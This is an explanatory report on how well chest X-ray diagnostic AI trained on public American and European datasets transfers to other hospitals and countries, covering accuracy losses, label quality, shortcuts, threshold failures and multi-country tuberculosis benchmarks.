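# Whether diagnostic AI trained on public medical images works safely in other populations, and how multi-country benchmarks could test it

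## What does it mean for a diagnostic model to transfer, and whose images is it trained on?

Diagnostic AI for medical images is software that takes an image, such as a chest X-ray, a brain scan, or a photograph of the retina or skin, and returns a score for one or more diseases. Developers train it on many images with known diagnoses. The patients in those images are the model's training population. The patients on whom a hospital or screening programme later uses the model are its target population, and they may live on another continent. Transfer is the extent to which the model's performance in the training population holds in the target population.

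Most of the evidence concerns chest X-rays, the most common imaging examination in the world and the one with the largest public collections. Automated reading is needed most where there are the fewest specialists. *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) reports that in 2015 Rwanda had 11 radiologists for 12 million people and Liberia had two for four million.

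### How a classifier learns

Training a classifier requires images labelled with the diseases or signs present in each. Hospitals already hold a radiologist's written report for most X-rays, so the makers of large collections usually use software to extract labels from the reports. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) describes one such program. It searches the summary of each report for phrases from a list drawn up by radiologists, uses grammatical rules to classify each match as present, absent or uncertain, and merges the matches into 14 labels. These include pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), pneumothorax (air trapped around a lung) and "No Finding", which applies when the program has marked no disease as present or uncertain. The rules must handle phrases such as "cannot exclude pneumothorax", which expresses doubt. A cruder rule would match the word "exclude" and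 record the disease as absent.

Training then links images to labels. Irvin and colleagues shrink each X-ray to 320 by 320 pixels and feed it to a neural network, which outputs a number p between 0 and 1 for each label. If the label is y (1 for present, 0 for absent), the penalty for that output is

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

This penalty is close to zero when p is near the right answer and grows without limit as p approaches the wrong one. The training program adjusts the network's internal weights, 16 images at a time, to reduce the total penalty. The network can use any feature of the picture that lowers the penalty, whether or not it is a sign of disease. *PadChest* (Bustos, Salinas and colleagues, 2019) lists tubes, catheters and the patient's position as features that networks exploit. Such a feature is called a shortcut, and it may no longer help predict disease at another hospital.

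### Measuring a classifier on 1,000 patients

To turn the score into a decision, somebody has to choose a threshold, above which the output counts as positive. Suppose a clinic tests 1,000 people, of whom 100 have the disease. The prevalence is 10%. At the chosen threshold an invented model gives these results:

| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags | 90 | 180 | 270 |
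| Model clears | 10 | 720 | 730 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of sick people whom the model flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of healthy people whom it clears, here 720 of 900, or 80%. A doctor seeing a flagged patient also wants to know the chance that the patient is sick, which is 90 in 270, or one in three. That chance depends on prevalence. If the model is used where only 1% of those tested have the disease, and its sensitivity and specificity stay the same, it will flag 9 sick people and 198 healthy ones of every 1,000 people tested, so only about one flagged patient in 23 will be sick.

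AUC summarises performance over all possible thresholds. It is the probability that a random sick patient gets a higher score than a random healthy one, so 0.5 is equivalent to chance and 1 is perfect. AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If every score were halved in a new hospital, the AUC would stay the same, but a threshold of 0.5 would flag nobody. Halving the scores would also ruin the model's calibration, which is the agreement between its predicted probabilities and how often the disease is present. When a model is well calibrated, about 30% of patients with a score of 0.3 have the disease.

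Every cell of the table depends on knowing which patients are sick. The test or judgement used to decide this is called the reference standard. It may be a laboratory culture, a biopsy or an expert reading; Irvin and colleagues used the consensus of five radiologists for their 500 test examinations. In most public training data, it is a label that software extracted from a radiologist's report. For some diseases, even a perfect reading of the image is not enough for a diagnosis. Bustos and colleagues note that doctors diagnose pneumonia partly from symptoms, physical examination and laboratory tests, none of which appear in an X-ray, so a model can match every label and still misdiagnose some patients.

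### Distribution shift

A distribution shift is any difference between the joint distribution of images and diagnoses in the training data and the one in the target population. Musa, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Cross-Population Shifts in Medical Imaging Analysis*, separate changes in the images from changes in the diagnosis that goes with a given image. Using portable X-ray machines in place of high-resolution hospital scanners would change the images, while different criteria for pneumonia at two hospitals would change the diagnosis given to the same image.

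Demographic shift is the part of this that comes from differences in patients' age, sex, ancestry or other illnesses. A hospital in another country will usually differ from the training hospital in its patients, machines and reporting habits at once. Musa and colleagues add that patients in poorly resourced settings often reach a doctor at a later stage of disease. An external test, which uses data from a place that contributed nothing to training, measures the combined effect, so a fall in performance does not by itself show that patients' ancestry or age was responsible.

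*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports statistically significant shifts between six public chest X-ray collections in every type of distribution examined. With tens of thousands of images, even trivial differences are statistically significant, so the size of the differences is more informative.

### The public chest X-ray collections

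The table lists six image collections that recur throughout this literature. The percentages for the first four come from Yang and colleagues, who left out images without a recorded age or sex. The percentages for the last two come from the papers that introduced those collections.

| Collection | Place and years | Images (patients) | Female | Aged 60 or over | Race recorded | "No Finding" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
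| MIMIC-CXR | One hospital, Boston, 2011–2016 | 377,110 (65,379) | 47.8% | 55.1% | Yes | 39.8% |
| CheXpert | Stanford Hospital, California, 2002–2017 | 224,316 (65,240) | 40.7% | 55.0% | Yes | 10.0% |
| NIH ChestX-ray14 | NIH Clinical Center, Maryland, 1992–2015 | 112,120 (30,805) | 43.5% | 23.6% | No | 53.8% |
| PadChest | One hospital, Alicante, Spain, 2009–2017 | 160,868 (about 67,000) | 50.4% | 60.6% | No | 34.9% |
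| VinDr-CXR | Two hospitals, Hanoi, 2018–2020 | 18,000 (no patient identifiers) | 47.8% | Median age 44 | No | 70.7% |
| BRAX | One hospital, São Paulo, before COVID-19 | 40,967 (19,351) | Not stated | Not stated | No | 71.0% |

The VinDr-CXR percentages and median age describe its 15,000 training images. Five of the six collections come from a single institution, and the way each one selected its patients affects what it contains. For MIMIC-CXR, Johnson and colleagues started with everyone who had a chest X-ray in the Boston hospital's emergency department, then added all other chest X-rays of the same people from those years. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) describes MIMIC-CXR as intensive-care data, which is narrower than what Johnson and colleagues collected.

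Only two of the collections, both American, have race labels that allow a direct comparison of racial groups: MIMIC-CXR, from Boston, and CheXpert, from Stanford. White patients account for 61.0% of the images in MIMIC-CXR and 56.4% in CheXpert, Black patients for 15.6% and 5.4%, and Asian patients for 3.1% and 10.5%. A researcher who finds a racial gap in the Boston images can check whether it persists in the Stanford images, but not in any other large public collection.

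The disease mix varies even more than the demographics. "No Finding" applies to 10.0% of CheXpert images and 53.8% of the NIH collection. Pleural effusion appears in 38.6% of CheXpert images and 5.9% of PadChest's, and pneumothorax in 8.7% and 0.3%, respectively. These figures also depend on how each team labeled its images, so they don't directly measure the health of Californians and Spaniards. In *ChestX-ray8*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017) first marked 84,312 of 108,948 NIH images as normal, or 77%. After they added six diseases to the original eight and updated the software's labels, 60,412 of 112,120 images from the same hospital had no finding, or 54%.

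Labelling cannot explain every difference between datasets, though. Similar software extracted the MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert labels from radiology reports, yet *Recalibration of deep learning models for abnormality detection in smartphone-captured chest radiograph* lists "No finding" for 33.3% of the MIMIC-CXR training images, from Boston, and 8.85% of the CheXpert ones, from Stanford. Differences in the patients or in radiologists' reporting habits could produce such a gap.

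Software that labels images from their radiology reports makes mistakes. Wang and colleagues compared their software with human annotations of reports from Indiana. Of the reports it marked as pneumonia, 66% described pneumonia, and it found 40% of the reports that described a mass. The sample was small, with only 40 reports of pneumonia and 15 of a mass. Rafferty and Rajan reproduce a MIMIC-CXR report that is labelled pneumonia but ends "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia". Reis, de Paiva and colleagues (2022), in *BRAX, Brazilian labeled chest x-ray dataset*, had two radiologists review 1,000 reports and found that 70% of the software's "No Finding" labels were right, and that it missed almost no reports that truly had no findings. If those rates hold for the whole collection, the true share without findings is closer to 50% than to the 71% the software labelled.

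Two teams relied more on human labellers. Physicians labelled 27% of the PadChest reports by hand, and Bustos and colleagues trained a neural network on these to label the rest. *VinDr-CXR* (Nguyen, Lam and colleagues, 2022) used 17 radiologists, with three labelling each training image and five labelling each test image. The VinDr-CXR figures also depend on which images are included. Yang and colleagues kept only the 6,354 images with a recorded age and sex, and among these "No Finding" drops to 41.2%. More than a fifth of the patients in that subset are listed as 18 or younger, although Nguyen and colleagues had filtered out children's scans, so some of the recorded ages are probably wrong.

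### Where the images come from

Musa and colleagues reviewed 50 studies, published from 2020 to 2025, of how imaging models perform when the population changes. Nearly 80% used the NIH collection, CheXpert or MIMIC-CXR as their main source. The review's list of public datasets includes only one from Africa, a Nigerian collection of 2,000 X-rays. Newer kinds of model use the same collections. *CXR-LLaVA* presents a language model that interprets chest X-rays. Three American institutions supplied about 79% of its training images, and Vietnam supplied under 3%.

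The best available counts for other types of image are second-hand. *From Data Poverty to Data Sovereignty* (2026), a viewpoint article whose authors promote an Indian programme of medical image datasets, summarises several reviews. One covered 7,314 studies of clinical AI and traced 71% of the datasets to ten high-income countries, including 41% to the United States. A review of eye images found 94 open datasets with 507,724 images, mostly from Asia, North America and Europe. The eye data are less Western than the chest data, but little of it comes from Africa or South America. A review of 110 magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) datasets found none from a low- or middle-income country. Skin images are harder to summarise. The ISIC collection that Yang and colleagues used holds 32,259 images from several international sites, and they compared patient groups in it by age and sex, not by country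 or skin tone.

Age is another gap. *Enhancing domain generalization in the AI-based analysis of chest radiographs* pools five of the six chest collections, and its median patient is 58 years old. *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification* describes the largest public set of labelled children's chest X-rays, which has 9,125 images, all from Vietnam. Neither includes many patients like those in countries with young populations.

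Researchers reuse the same few collections for practical reasons. Labelling takes medical training, so a team cannot hand the work to an online crowd, as the makers of everyday photograph collections do. Nguyen and colleagues add that data is hard to get out of hospitals and that each image needs several expert readers. Software that extracts labels from written reports saves much of this work, but most of it handles only English. For BRAX, Reis and colleagues had to translate the rules for negation and doubt into Portuguese and have three radiologists revise them. To protect privacy, Johnson and colleagues removed names and dates from the images as well as the reports, and had two people check each of 6,900 X-rays for any that remained. Musa and colleagues also blame European and American privacy law, which restricts moving patient data between institutions and across borders. Once a collection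 is public, researchers use it even more, because a new model is easiest to compare with older ones on the same images.

### What "safely" adds to "accurately"

A model transfers safely when the errors that harm patients stay rare in the target population and someone can notice if they don't. Accuracy, the share of correct answers, guarantees neither. The invented model above classifies 810 of its 1,000 patients correctly, while a program that cleared everybody would classify 900 correctly and miss every sick person.

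Yang and colleagues choose which error to count by its harm to the patient, so they measure underdiagnosis. For a named disease, they count sick patients whom the model clears. For "No Finding", where a positive output means health, they count sick patients who receive that label. Rafferty and Rajan compare missed cases with false alarms for pneumonia, and note that a missed case may delay life-saving treatment, while a false alarm may lead to needless antibiotics and expense. The right balance between the two errors depends on the disease and on what the clinic can do for the people the model flags, so a threshold that suits a Boston hospital may be a poor choice for a district hospital that cannot confirm the result.

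False alarms are also easier to detect than missed cases. A false alarm usually leads to another test, which can correct it. A missed patient goes home, and the clinic's records won't show the error unless it follows up the people it cleared. In a well-staffed hospital, a radiologist also reads the X-ray and may catch the mistake. In a country with two radiologists, most patients would have no second reader, so the same sensitivity would leave more of them untreated.

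Regulators do not necessarily fill this gap. Yang and colleagues report that the US Food and Drug Administration does not require an external test and relies on the developer's own assessment. A review summarised in *From Data Poverty to Data Sovereignty* found that 9% of the agency's files on AI devices included a prospective study for monitoring the product once it was on the market.

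## How much accuracy is lost when a chest X-ray model is tested in another hospital or country?

Developers tested the early chest X-ray models on held-back images from the same hospitals that supplied the training data. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, knew of no earlier study that had tested such a model at a different hospital. They gathered 158,323 X-rays from three American hospital systems: the NIH Clinical Center in Maryland, Mount Sinai in New York and a network in Indiana. They trained three versions of the same type of neural network to detect pneumonia, one on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and kept the Indiana images for testing. The table gives each version's AUC on images it had not been trained on.

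| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The NIH model lost 5.5 points (a point is 0.01) of AUC at Mount Sinai, and the Mount Sinai model lost 8.5 points at NIH. Neither model lost a statistically significant amount in Indiana, but only 39 Indiana images showed pneumonia. The margin of error was therefore about eight points either way, so the test could easily have missed a real loss.

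The model trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test images, but only 0.733 and 0.805 when the researchers tested each hospital separately. The pooled score was higher because the prevalence of pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at NIH. More than nine in ten of the pneumonia images therefore came from Mount Sinai, and about eight in ten of the others came from NIH. A model that recognises the hospital can usually rank an image with pneumonia above one without it, even if it uses no information from the lungs. Zech and colleagues checked this by ignoring the images and scoring every patient with the average prevalence at their hospital, which gave an AUC of 0.861.

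A network trained to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from correctly identified 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of Indiana images. It used the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient to show left and right, but most small regions of an NIH image were enough on their own to identify the source. Another network separated Mount Sinai's emergency department X-rays from its inpatient X-rays, with no errors in 6,254 images. Zech and colleagues later learned that the emergency department and the wards used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the hospital stored the emergency images with black and white reversed.

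They tested whether this ability makes a model less accurate at a new hospital by building artificial training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals changed. With equal prevalence at the two hospitals, the model scored 0.739 on new images from them and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When prevalence was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the score on the training hospitals rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. With the imbalance reversed, the scores were 0.849 on the training hospitals and 0.683 in Indiana. This is good evidence that the shortcut inflated the score on the training hospitals, though the Indiana figures have the wide margins of error described above.

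A model with a larger drop can still be more accurate at the new hospital. Of the three models trained on the hospitals' real data, the one trained on data from both had the largest gap between its home score and its Indiana score, nearly 12 points, but also the highest Indiana score. A hospital in Indiana would have had more reason to care about that score than about the gap.

### How large is the average drop?

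Of the current measurements, Rafferty and Rajan's show the largest loss of accuracy. They trained seven network architectures on each of four public collections and tested all 28 models on all four. To reduce technical differences, they used only back-to-front images, the standard view of a standing patient, and six labels they could match across the collections. The table shows the AUC averaged over the six labels and seven architectures, with the lowest and highest values among the architectures in brackets.

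| Trained on | Tested on CheXpert (Stanford) | Tested on MIMIC-CXR (Boston) | Tested on NIH (Maryland) | Tested on PadChest (Spain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | **0.81** (0.74–0.85) | 0.63 (0.56–0.70) | 0.55 (0.48–0.61) | 0.70 (0.54–0.88) |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.52 (0.50–0.58) | **0.86** (0.76–0.89) | 0.56 (0.48–0.74) | 0.67 (0.49–0.86) |
| NIH | 0.51 (0.48–0.54) | 0.62 (0.51–0.69) | **0.90** (0.87–0.92) | 0.82 (0.72–0.90) |
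| PadChest | 0.59 (0.53–0.65) | 0.55 (0.48–0.68) | 0.81 (0.81–0.83) | **0.94** (0.92–0.94) |

The home results, in bold, average 0.88 and the external results average 0.63, a loss of 0.25. Several external results are no better than guessing. Another measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, reflects how many of the flagged patients are sick as the threshold varies. For one architecture trained in Spain, it fell from 0.81 at home to 0.21 at Stanford, where guessing would give about 0.17.

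Losses this large may not be typical. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a DenseNet on NIH images and tested it at Stanford. It scored 0.857 on NIH images and 0.824 at Stanford on the same eight findings. Rafferty and Rajan's DenseNet, also trained on NIH images, scored 0.516 at Stanford.

Chapagai and colleagues used 720 Stanford images labelled by radiologists, while Rafferty and Rajan used the software labels that come with the collection. Poor labels are unlikely to fully explain the near-chance results, because the same software labelled the Boston images, and the Boston models also scored close to chance at Stanford. Rafferty and Rajan removed many images of the more common classes before dividing the rest into training and test sets, which left between 14,180 and 35,892 images per collection.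 That step, or some difference in how they prepared the images, may have contributed. Until another team reproduces the near-chance results, a loss of 25 points looks more like the top of the range than a typical result.

Two other studies found smaller changes. In *Advancing human-centric AI for robust X-ray analysis through holistic self-supervised learning* (2026), Moutakanni, Bojanowski and colleagues trained classifiers on Stanford or Boston images and tested them on BRAX, the collection from São Paulo. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026) describes a Thai system tested on 5,992 cases from 13 hospitals across Thailand.

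| Source | Trained on | Tested on | AUC at home | AUC elsewhere | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zech and colleagues | NIH | Mount Sinai | 0.750 | 0.695 | −5.5 |
| Zech and colleagues | Mount Sinai | NIH | 0.802 | 0.717 | −8.5 |
| Chapagai and colleagues | NIH | Stanford | 0.857 | 0.824 | −3.3 |
| Chapagai and colleagues | NIH | Hanoi | 0.829 | 0.893 | +6.4 |
| Moutakanni and colleagues | Stanford | São Paulo | 0.883 | 0.783 | −10.0 |
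| Moutakanni and colleagues | Boston | São Paulo | 0.818 | 0.789 | −2.9 |
| *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* | Thai development site | 13 Thai hospitals | 0.994 | 0.970 | −2.4 |

Outside Rafferty and Rajan's study, most losses are between two and ten points, and models do not consistently lose more accuracy in another country than at another hospital in the same country. These figures measure only how well the models rank patients. Chapagai and colleagues found that thresholds chosen on NIH images transferred far worse than the rankings did.

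The two São Paulo rows show how much a drop depends on the home test. Both classifiers were tested on the same 40,967 Brazilian images and did almost equally well, yet one appears to have lost ten points and the other three. Radiologists labelled the small Stanford test set (668 images), whereas software labelled the Boston test set (5,159 images). A model usually scores higher against careful labels, so its score can drop further when the next test uses software labels, as BRAX does.

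The same effect can make a model look better abroad. Chapagai and colleagues suggest that their NIH model improved in Hanoi because five radiologists agreed on each Vietnamese label, whereas software produced the NIH labels. Zech and colleagues predicted this kind of result in 2018. The Hanoi X-rays may also have been easier to interpret. All of them are back-to-front views, while 38% of the NIH test images are front-to-back, a view that hospitals often use for patients too ill to stand. The six-point rise does show that the model still worked on another continent, but it is not evidence that the model reads X-rays of Vietnamese patients better than those of American patients.

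*From Data Poverty to Data Sovereignty* reports a much larger loss for Africa. It says that models trained on American and European chest X-rays lose up to 25 points of AUC in African populations, even after standard transfer learning, in which developers adapt an existing model with further training. It cites *Mitigating machine learning bias between high income and low–middle income countries* (Yang, Clifton and colleagues, 2024), but that study screened people for COVID-19 from blood tests and vital signs, in four British hospital groups and one hospital in Ho Chi Minh City. It included no X-rays and no African patients. Its basic neural network had an AUC of 0.72 in Vietnam and 0.85 to 0.90 at the British sites, but the training data included Vietnamese patients, so the Vietnamese result was not an external test either.

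The cited source therefore does not support the 25-point figure for Africa. The true loss could still be large, but none of the tests in the table above took place in an African hospital, so they cannot be used to estimate it.

### Do foundation models lose less?

A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. In principle, it could transfer better than a conventional classifier because it learns more than how to tell a few labels apart at one hospital.

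Moutakanni and colleagues trained their model, RayDINO, without labels on 840,000 X-rays from the three large American collections and PadChest. The network learned to produce matching descriptions of two differently cropped and distorted copies of an image, and to predict hidden patches from the surrounding ones. The researchers then froze the network and trained a small classifier on top of it, using labels from Stanford or Boston. They did the same with five other foundation models.

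In São Paulo, RayDINO scored 0.783 with the Stanford labels and 0.789 with the Boston labels, while the next best models scored 0.758 and 0.767. The external comparison was fair because none of the six models had been trained on Brazilian images, and with so many test images the differences are very unlikely to be due to chance. But they are only two to three points, and RayDINO still scored below its home scores. Its advantage may also come partly from size. RayDINO has 307 million adjustable weights, while the others have between 55 and 91 million, and the team found that larger versions of its model performed better.

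Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared a wider range of models in *Benchmarking Chest X-ray Diagnosis Models Across Multinational Datasets*. They tested five foundation models and three conventional networks on 37 tasks, most of which involved detecting one disease or sign. The X-rays came from six public datasets, mainly from the United States, Spain, Vietnam and India, and three private datasets from hospitals in China. Training for all five foundation models included matching X-rays with text. Xu, Li and colleagues concluded that the foundation models outperformed the conventional ones and that one of them, MAVL, did best, ranking first on 14 of the 37 public tasks.

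The public images in this benchmark are a weak test of transfer, because several models had trained on the collections used to test them. MAVL's training data included the NIH collection, CheXpert and PadChest. Two of the conventional networks, DenseNet and ResNet, had trained on all three and others. The private Chinese images are a better test, since no model had trained on them. The table compares mean AUC on the four Chinese tasks with mean AUC on 11 public tasks that all eight models could perform.

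| Model | Type | 11 public tasks | 4 Chinese tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAVL | Foundation | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| MedKLIP | Foundation | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| ResNet | Conventional | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| DenseNet | Conventional | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| CheXzero | Foundation | 0.70–0.75 | 0.77 |
| BioViL-T | Foundation | 0.70–0.75 | 0.72 |
| PsPG | Foundation | 0.70–0.75 | 0.64 |
| X-Raydar | Conventional | 0.49 | 0.36 |

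The paper gives results on public data for CheXzero, BioViL-T and PsPG only as a range. On the Chinese images, from Nanjing, a conventional ResNet beat these three foundation models and came close to the best two, MAVL and MedKLIP, so the term "foundation model" is a poor guide to performance there. MAVL and MedKLIP both learned from disease labels as well as image-text pairs, so their lead may owe as much to the labels as to the new method.

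X-Raydar's AUC of 0.36 seems more likely to come from a mismatch in how the benchmark prepared the images or read the model's outputs than from a real failure of transfer on that scale. The paper attributes the low scores to overfitting on British data, since the model was trained on 2.5 million British examinations. But a model that has lost all its skill should still score 0.5, and reversing X-Raydar's output would have raised its AUC to 0.64.

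Many foundation models have a further weakness, which is that their answers depend on how the user words the question. Such a model converts an X-ray into a list of numbers, v, and converts a written description (a prompt) into a list of the same length. Akhtar, Tanveer and Arshad (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, used this to screen for tuberculosis. They compared each X-ray with a description of tuberculosis, q₁, and a description of its absence, q₀, and calculated the score

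s = exp(α v·q₁) / [exp(α v·q₀) + exp(α v·q₁)]

Here v·q measures how similar the image is to the description, and α is a constant the model learned in training. The order of the patients depends only on v·(q₁ − q₀). Rewording the descriptions changes q₁ and q₀, so it can reorder the patients even if the model and images stay the same.

Akhtar and colleagues tested five sets of wording on four models, three of them medical. Changing the wording changed the AUC significantly in 21 of 48 comparisons. Some of the alternatives differed in meaning as well as style. For example, a patient without tuberculosis may have pneumonia, so "a normal chest radiograph" does not mean the same thing as an absence of tuberculosis.

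In *Beyond the Prompt*, Fay, Delbrouck and colleagues (2026) tested MedImageInsight, another model that links images with text, on datasets similar to those it had learned from. The share of pneumonia cases it found varied by up to 56% with the wording of the prompt. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures agreement between yes-or-no predictions and the true answers, varied by up to 46%. To address this, they combined several prompts and several versions of the image representation. Where few labelled examples were available, this beat further training by up to 43% in adults and 35% in children on the same coefficient.

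A published AUC for one of these models therefore measures the model and its prompt together. CheXzero and BioViL-T had modest scores in the multinational benchmark, but might have scored higher with differently worded prompts. A hospital that rewrites or translates the prompt can no longer rely on the earlier test.

### How much does the loss vary between sites, diseases and patients?

In Rafferty and Rajan's results, performance depended heavily on where the models were tested. Models trained on the other three collections averaged between 0.51 and 0.59 on Stanford's images, but between 0.67 and 0.82 on PadChest, the Spanish collection. Transfer between PadChest and the American NIH collection worked fairly well in both directions, at 0.82 and 0.81. Transfer between Boston and Stanford was much worse, although both are in the United States.

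Rafferty and Rajan conclude that the pair of datasets matters more than the choice of architecture. This holds for tests at Stanford, where all seven architectures did badly, but it is less convincing for tests on the Spanish PadChest images, where scores varied widely. Among the models trained in Boston, one architecture scored 0.49 on PadChest and another 0.86. Among those trained at Stanford, ResNet50 scored 0.59 and the closely related ResNet101 scored 0.88, which was higher than its score on Stanford images. Rafferty and Rajan trained each model only once, however. A second run of the same architecture from a different random starting point might have differed just as widely, so these gaps may reflect luck in training more than design.

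Averages over several diseases can also hide severe failures in one of them. Akhtar and colleagues trained five copies of a conventional network to detect tuberculosis, using labels from the TBX11K collection. The networks reached an AUC of 0.999 on held-back images from that collection but only 0.629 on each of two external collections, a loss of 37 points. Removing images that might appear in more than one collection reduced the gap but did not close it.

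Whether the comparison patients are healthy or sick can change the AUC about as much as testing in another country. Akhtar and colleagues showed this within a single dataset, TBX11K. They compared 200 tuberculosis images first with images from 800 healthy people, then with images from 800 people who had other illnesses. The AUC of the four image-and-text models was between 8 and 31 points lower in the second comparison. On Vietnamese images, the three medical models separated tuberculosis from normal X-rays much better than from pneumonia or lung tumours. When a tuberculosis patient was paired with a patient who had either of those diseases, the models gave the patient without tuberculosis the higher tuberculosis score more than half the time.

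The high Chinese scores in the multinational benchmark may partly reflect an easier mix of cases. The dataset that Xu and colleagues used for collapsed lungs and fractures consisted of 916 normal X-rays, 69 with a collapsed lung and 89 with a fracture. In a real clinic, many patients have other lung diseases, which would make collapsed lungs and fractures harder for a model to identify.

Testing on children instead of adults reduced accuracy more than most of the moves between countries did. Xu and colleagues tested the eight models for pneumonia in adults and in children from Nanjing. The average AUC was 0.81 in adults and 0.57 in children, a loss of 24 points. This estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 3 to 46 points) and includes the doubtful X-Raydar results. The loss also varied widely between models. CheXzero fell from 0.79 to 0.53 and MAVL from 0.95 to 0.81, while ResNet fell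 only from 0.95 to 0.91. The children's dataset has 371 images, which is enough to reveal a large problem but too few to determine which model is best for children.

### Does the best model at home stay the best elsewhere?

A hospital with no test data of its own might choose the model that scores highest on a public dataset. This works only if the models rank in the same order on the hospital's patients, even if their scores fall. If every model lost ten points, the highest-scoring one would still be the right choice.

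Rafferty and Rajan's results give little support to that approach. They tested models from each of four training collections on three external datasets, giving 12 comparisons. In only one did the architecture with the highest internal AUC also have the highest external AUC, which is no better than picking one of the seven architectures at random. ConvNeXt-B was clearly the worst of the Boston-trained models on the internal test, with an AUC of 0.76, but the best of them at both Stanford and NIH. However, the internal AUCs of the leading architectures were often less than 0.01 apart, and each model was trained only once, so some changes in ranking were inevitable.

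Large performance differences between models hold up better than small ones when the models are tested elsewhere. In the multinational benchmark, MAVL and MedKLIP led on both the public and the Chinese tasks, and X-Raydar came last on both, while DenseNet and ResNet changed places. Chapagai and colleagues compared a DenseNet with a vision transformer, a newer type of network, and the DenseNet stayed slightly ahead in Maryland, at Stanford and in Hanoi. Moutakanni and colleagues found that the ranking of two closely matched models changed. At Stanford, UniChest scored 0.889 and RayDINO 0.883, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. In São Paulo, RayDINO was clearly first and UniChest was third or lower.

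A public ranking can therefore help a hospital rule out a model that scores far below the others, but it is a poor guide to which of two models with scores a point apart will do better on the hospital's own patients. Akhtar and colleagues found that no model led on every tuberculosis dataset and every measure of reliability.

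## Why can a model rank patients well in a new country and still miss the sick?

AUC measures how well a model ranks patients, but clinics use a score threshold to decide whom to flag. Most chest X-ray models lose two to ten points of AUC at a new hospital. Performance at a threshold carried over from the old hospital can drop much more.

Suppose a model's scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for healthy people and on 2 for sick people. Its AUC is 0.92, and a threshold of 0.72 gives a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 76%. At a second hospital, the X-ray machine produces paler images, and every score comes out 1 lower. The AUC is still 0.92, but with the same threshold the model now finds only 61% of the sick. Specificity rises to 96%, so the staff would see fewer false alarms and might think the model had improved. Lowering the threshold to −0.28 would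 restore the original sensitivity and specificity.

The ranking usually gets somewhat worse too, and then no threshold can restore both sensitivity and specificity. A respectable AUC does not guarantee that a good threshold exists, because AUC averages over all thresholds, including ones that miss half the sick. *Benchmarking Classification Tasks of Chest X-ray AI* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) expanded the multinational benchmark to ten models and 12 datasets and measured specificity at the threshold where a model catches 95% of cases. The best two models, MAVL and MedKLIP, cleared only 37% of the X-rays without the finding, and about four in five of the X-rays they flagged were false alarms.

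### A threshold that flagged almost nobody

In the September 2026 preprint *Cross-dataset transportability of pediatric chest X-ray deep learning across three countries*, Nazim-E-Alam of American International University-Bangladesh tested a pneumonia model trained on children's X-rays from Guangzhou, China. Nazim-E-Alam used set-aside Guangzhou images to choose the threshold with the highest specificity that still found at least 90% of pneumonia cases. The same model and threshold were then applied to 3,257 X-rays from Bangladesh and 1,077 from Vietnam. PYCAD, an imaging software company, summarises the results in *Pediatric CXR Model Ranks Abroad, Frozen Threshold Barely Fires*.

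| Tested in | AUC | Sensitivity at the main threshold | Sensitivity at a more lenient Guangzhou threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guangzhou | 0.976 | 95.1% | Not stated |
| Bangladesh | 0.798 | 6.2% | 69.0% |
| Vietnam | 0.742 | 0% | 15.9% |

The main threshold was 0.99997 because the model gave nearly all the sick children in Guangzhou scores almost equal to 1. A child in Bangladesh with a score of 0.999 would therefore have counted as healthy. A less extreme threshold would have missed fewer sick children, as the last column shows. Nazim-E-Alam chose that threshold after seeing the failure, though still using only Guangzhou data, and it missed five in six of the sick children in Vietnam because the model's scores had shifted between countries.

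Pneumonia was about as common in the Bangladeshi images as in the public Guangzhou collection. According to AuntMinnie's *Can adult-based AI models apply to pediatric chest x-ray imaging?*, the Guangzhou collection has 4,273 images with pneumonia and 1,583 without, a prevalence of 73%. The alert rates PYCAD gives for Bangladesh imply almost the same prevalence there.

The model's ability to rank the children in Bangladesh may also have come partly from shortcuts. Its AUC was 0.798, but it still scored 0.719 when given only the background of each image.

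### One tuberculosis threshold in seven countries

Tuberculosis programmes already rely on thresholds. Software scores a chest X-ray, and people whose score is above the threshold give sputum for a laboratory test that can confirm the disease. The World Health Organization (WHO) has endorsed such software for adults. WHO's minimum target for this kind of initial test, called a triage test, is 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity.

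Worodria, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *A multi-country head-to-head accuracy comparison*, tested seven commercial products against that target. They included 3,901 adults who had been coughing for at least two weeks and came to outpatient clinics in India, Madagascar, the Philippines, South Africa, Tanzania, Uganda and Vietnam. At 90% sensitivity, specificity ranged from 30.9% to 73.5% across the products. Three reached the 70% target: CAD4TB from the Netherlands, qXR from India and INSIGHT CXR from South Korea. CAD4TB had the highest specificity.

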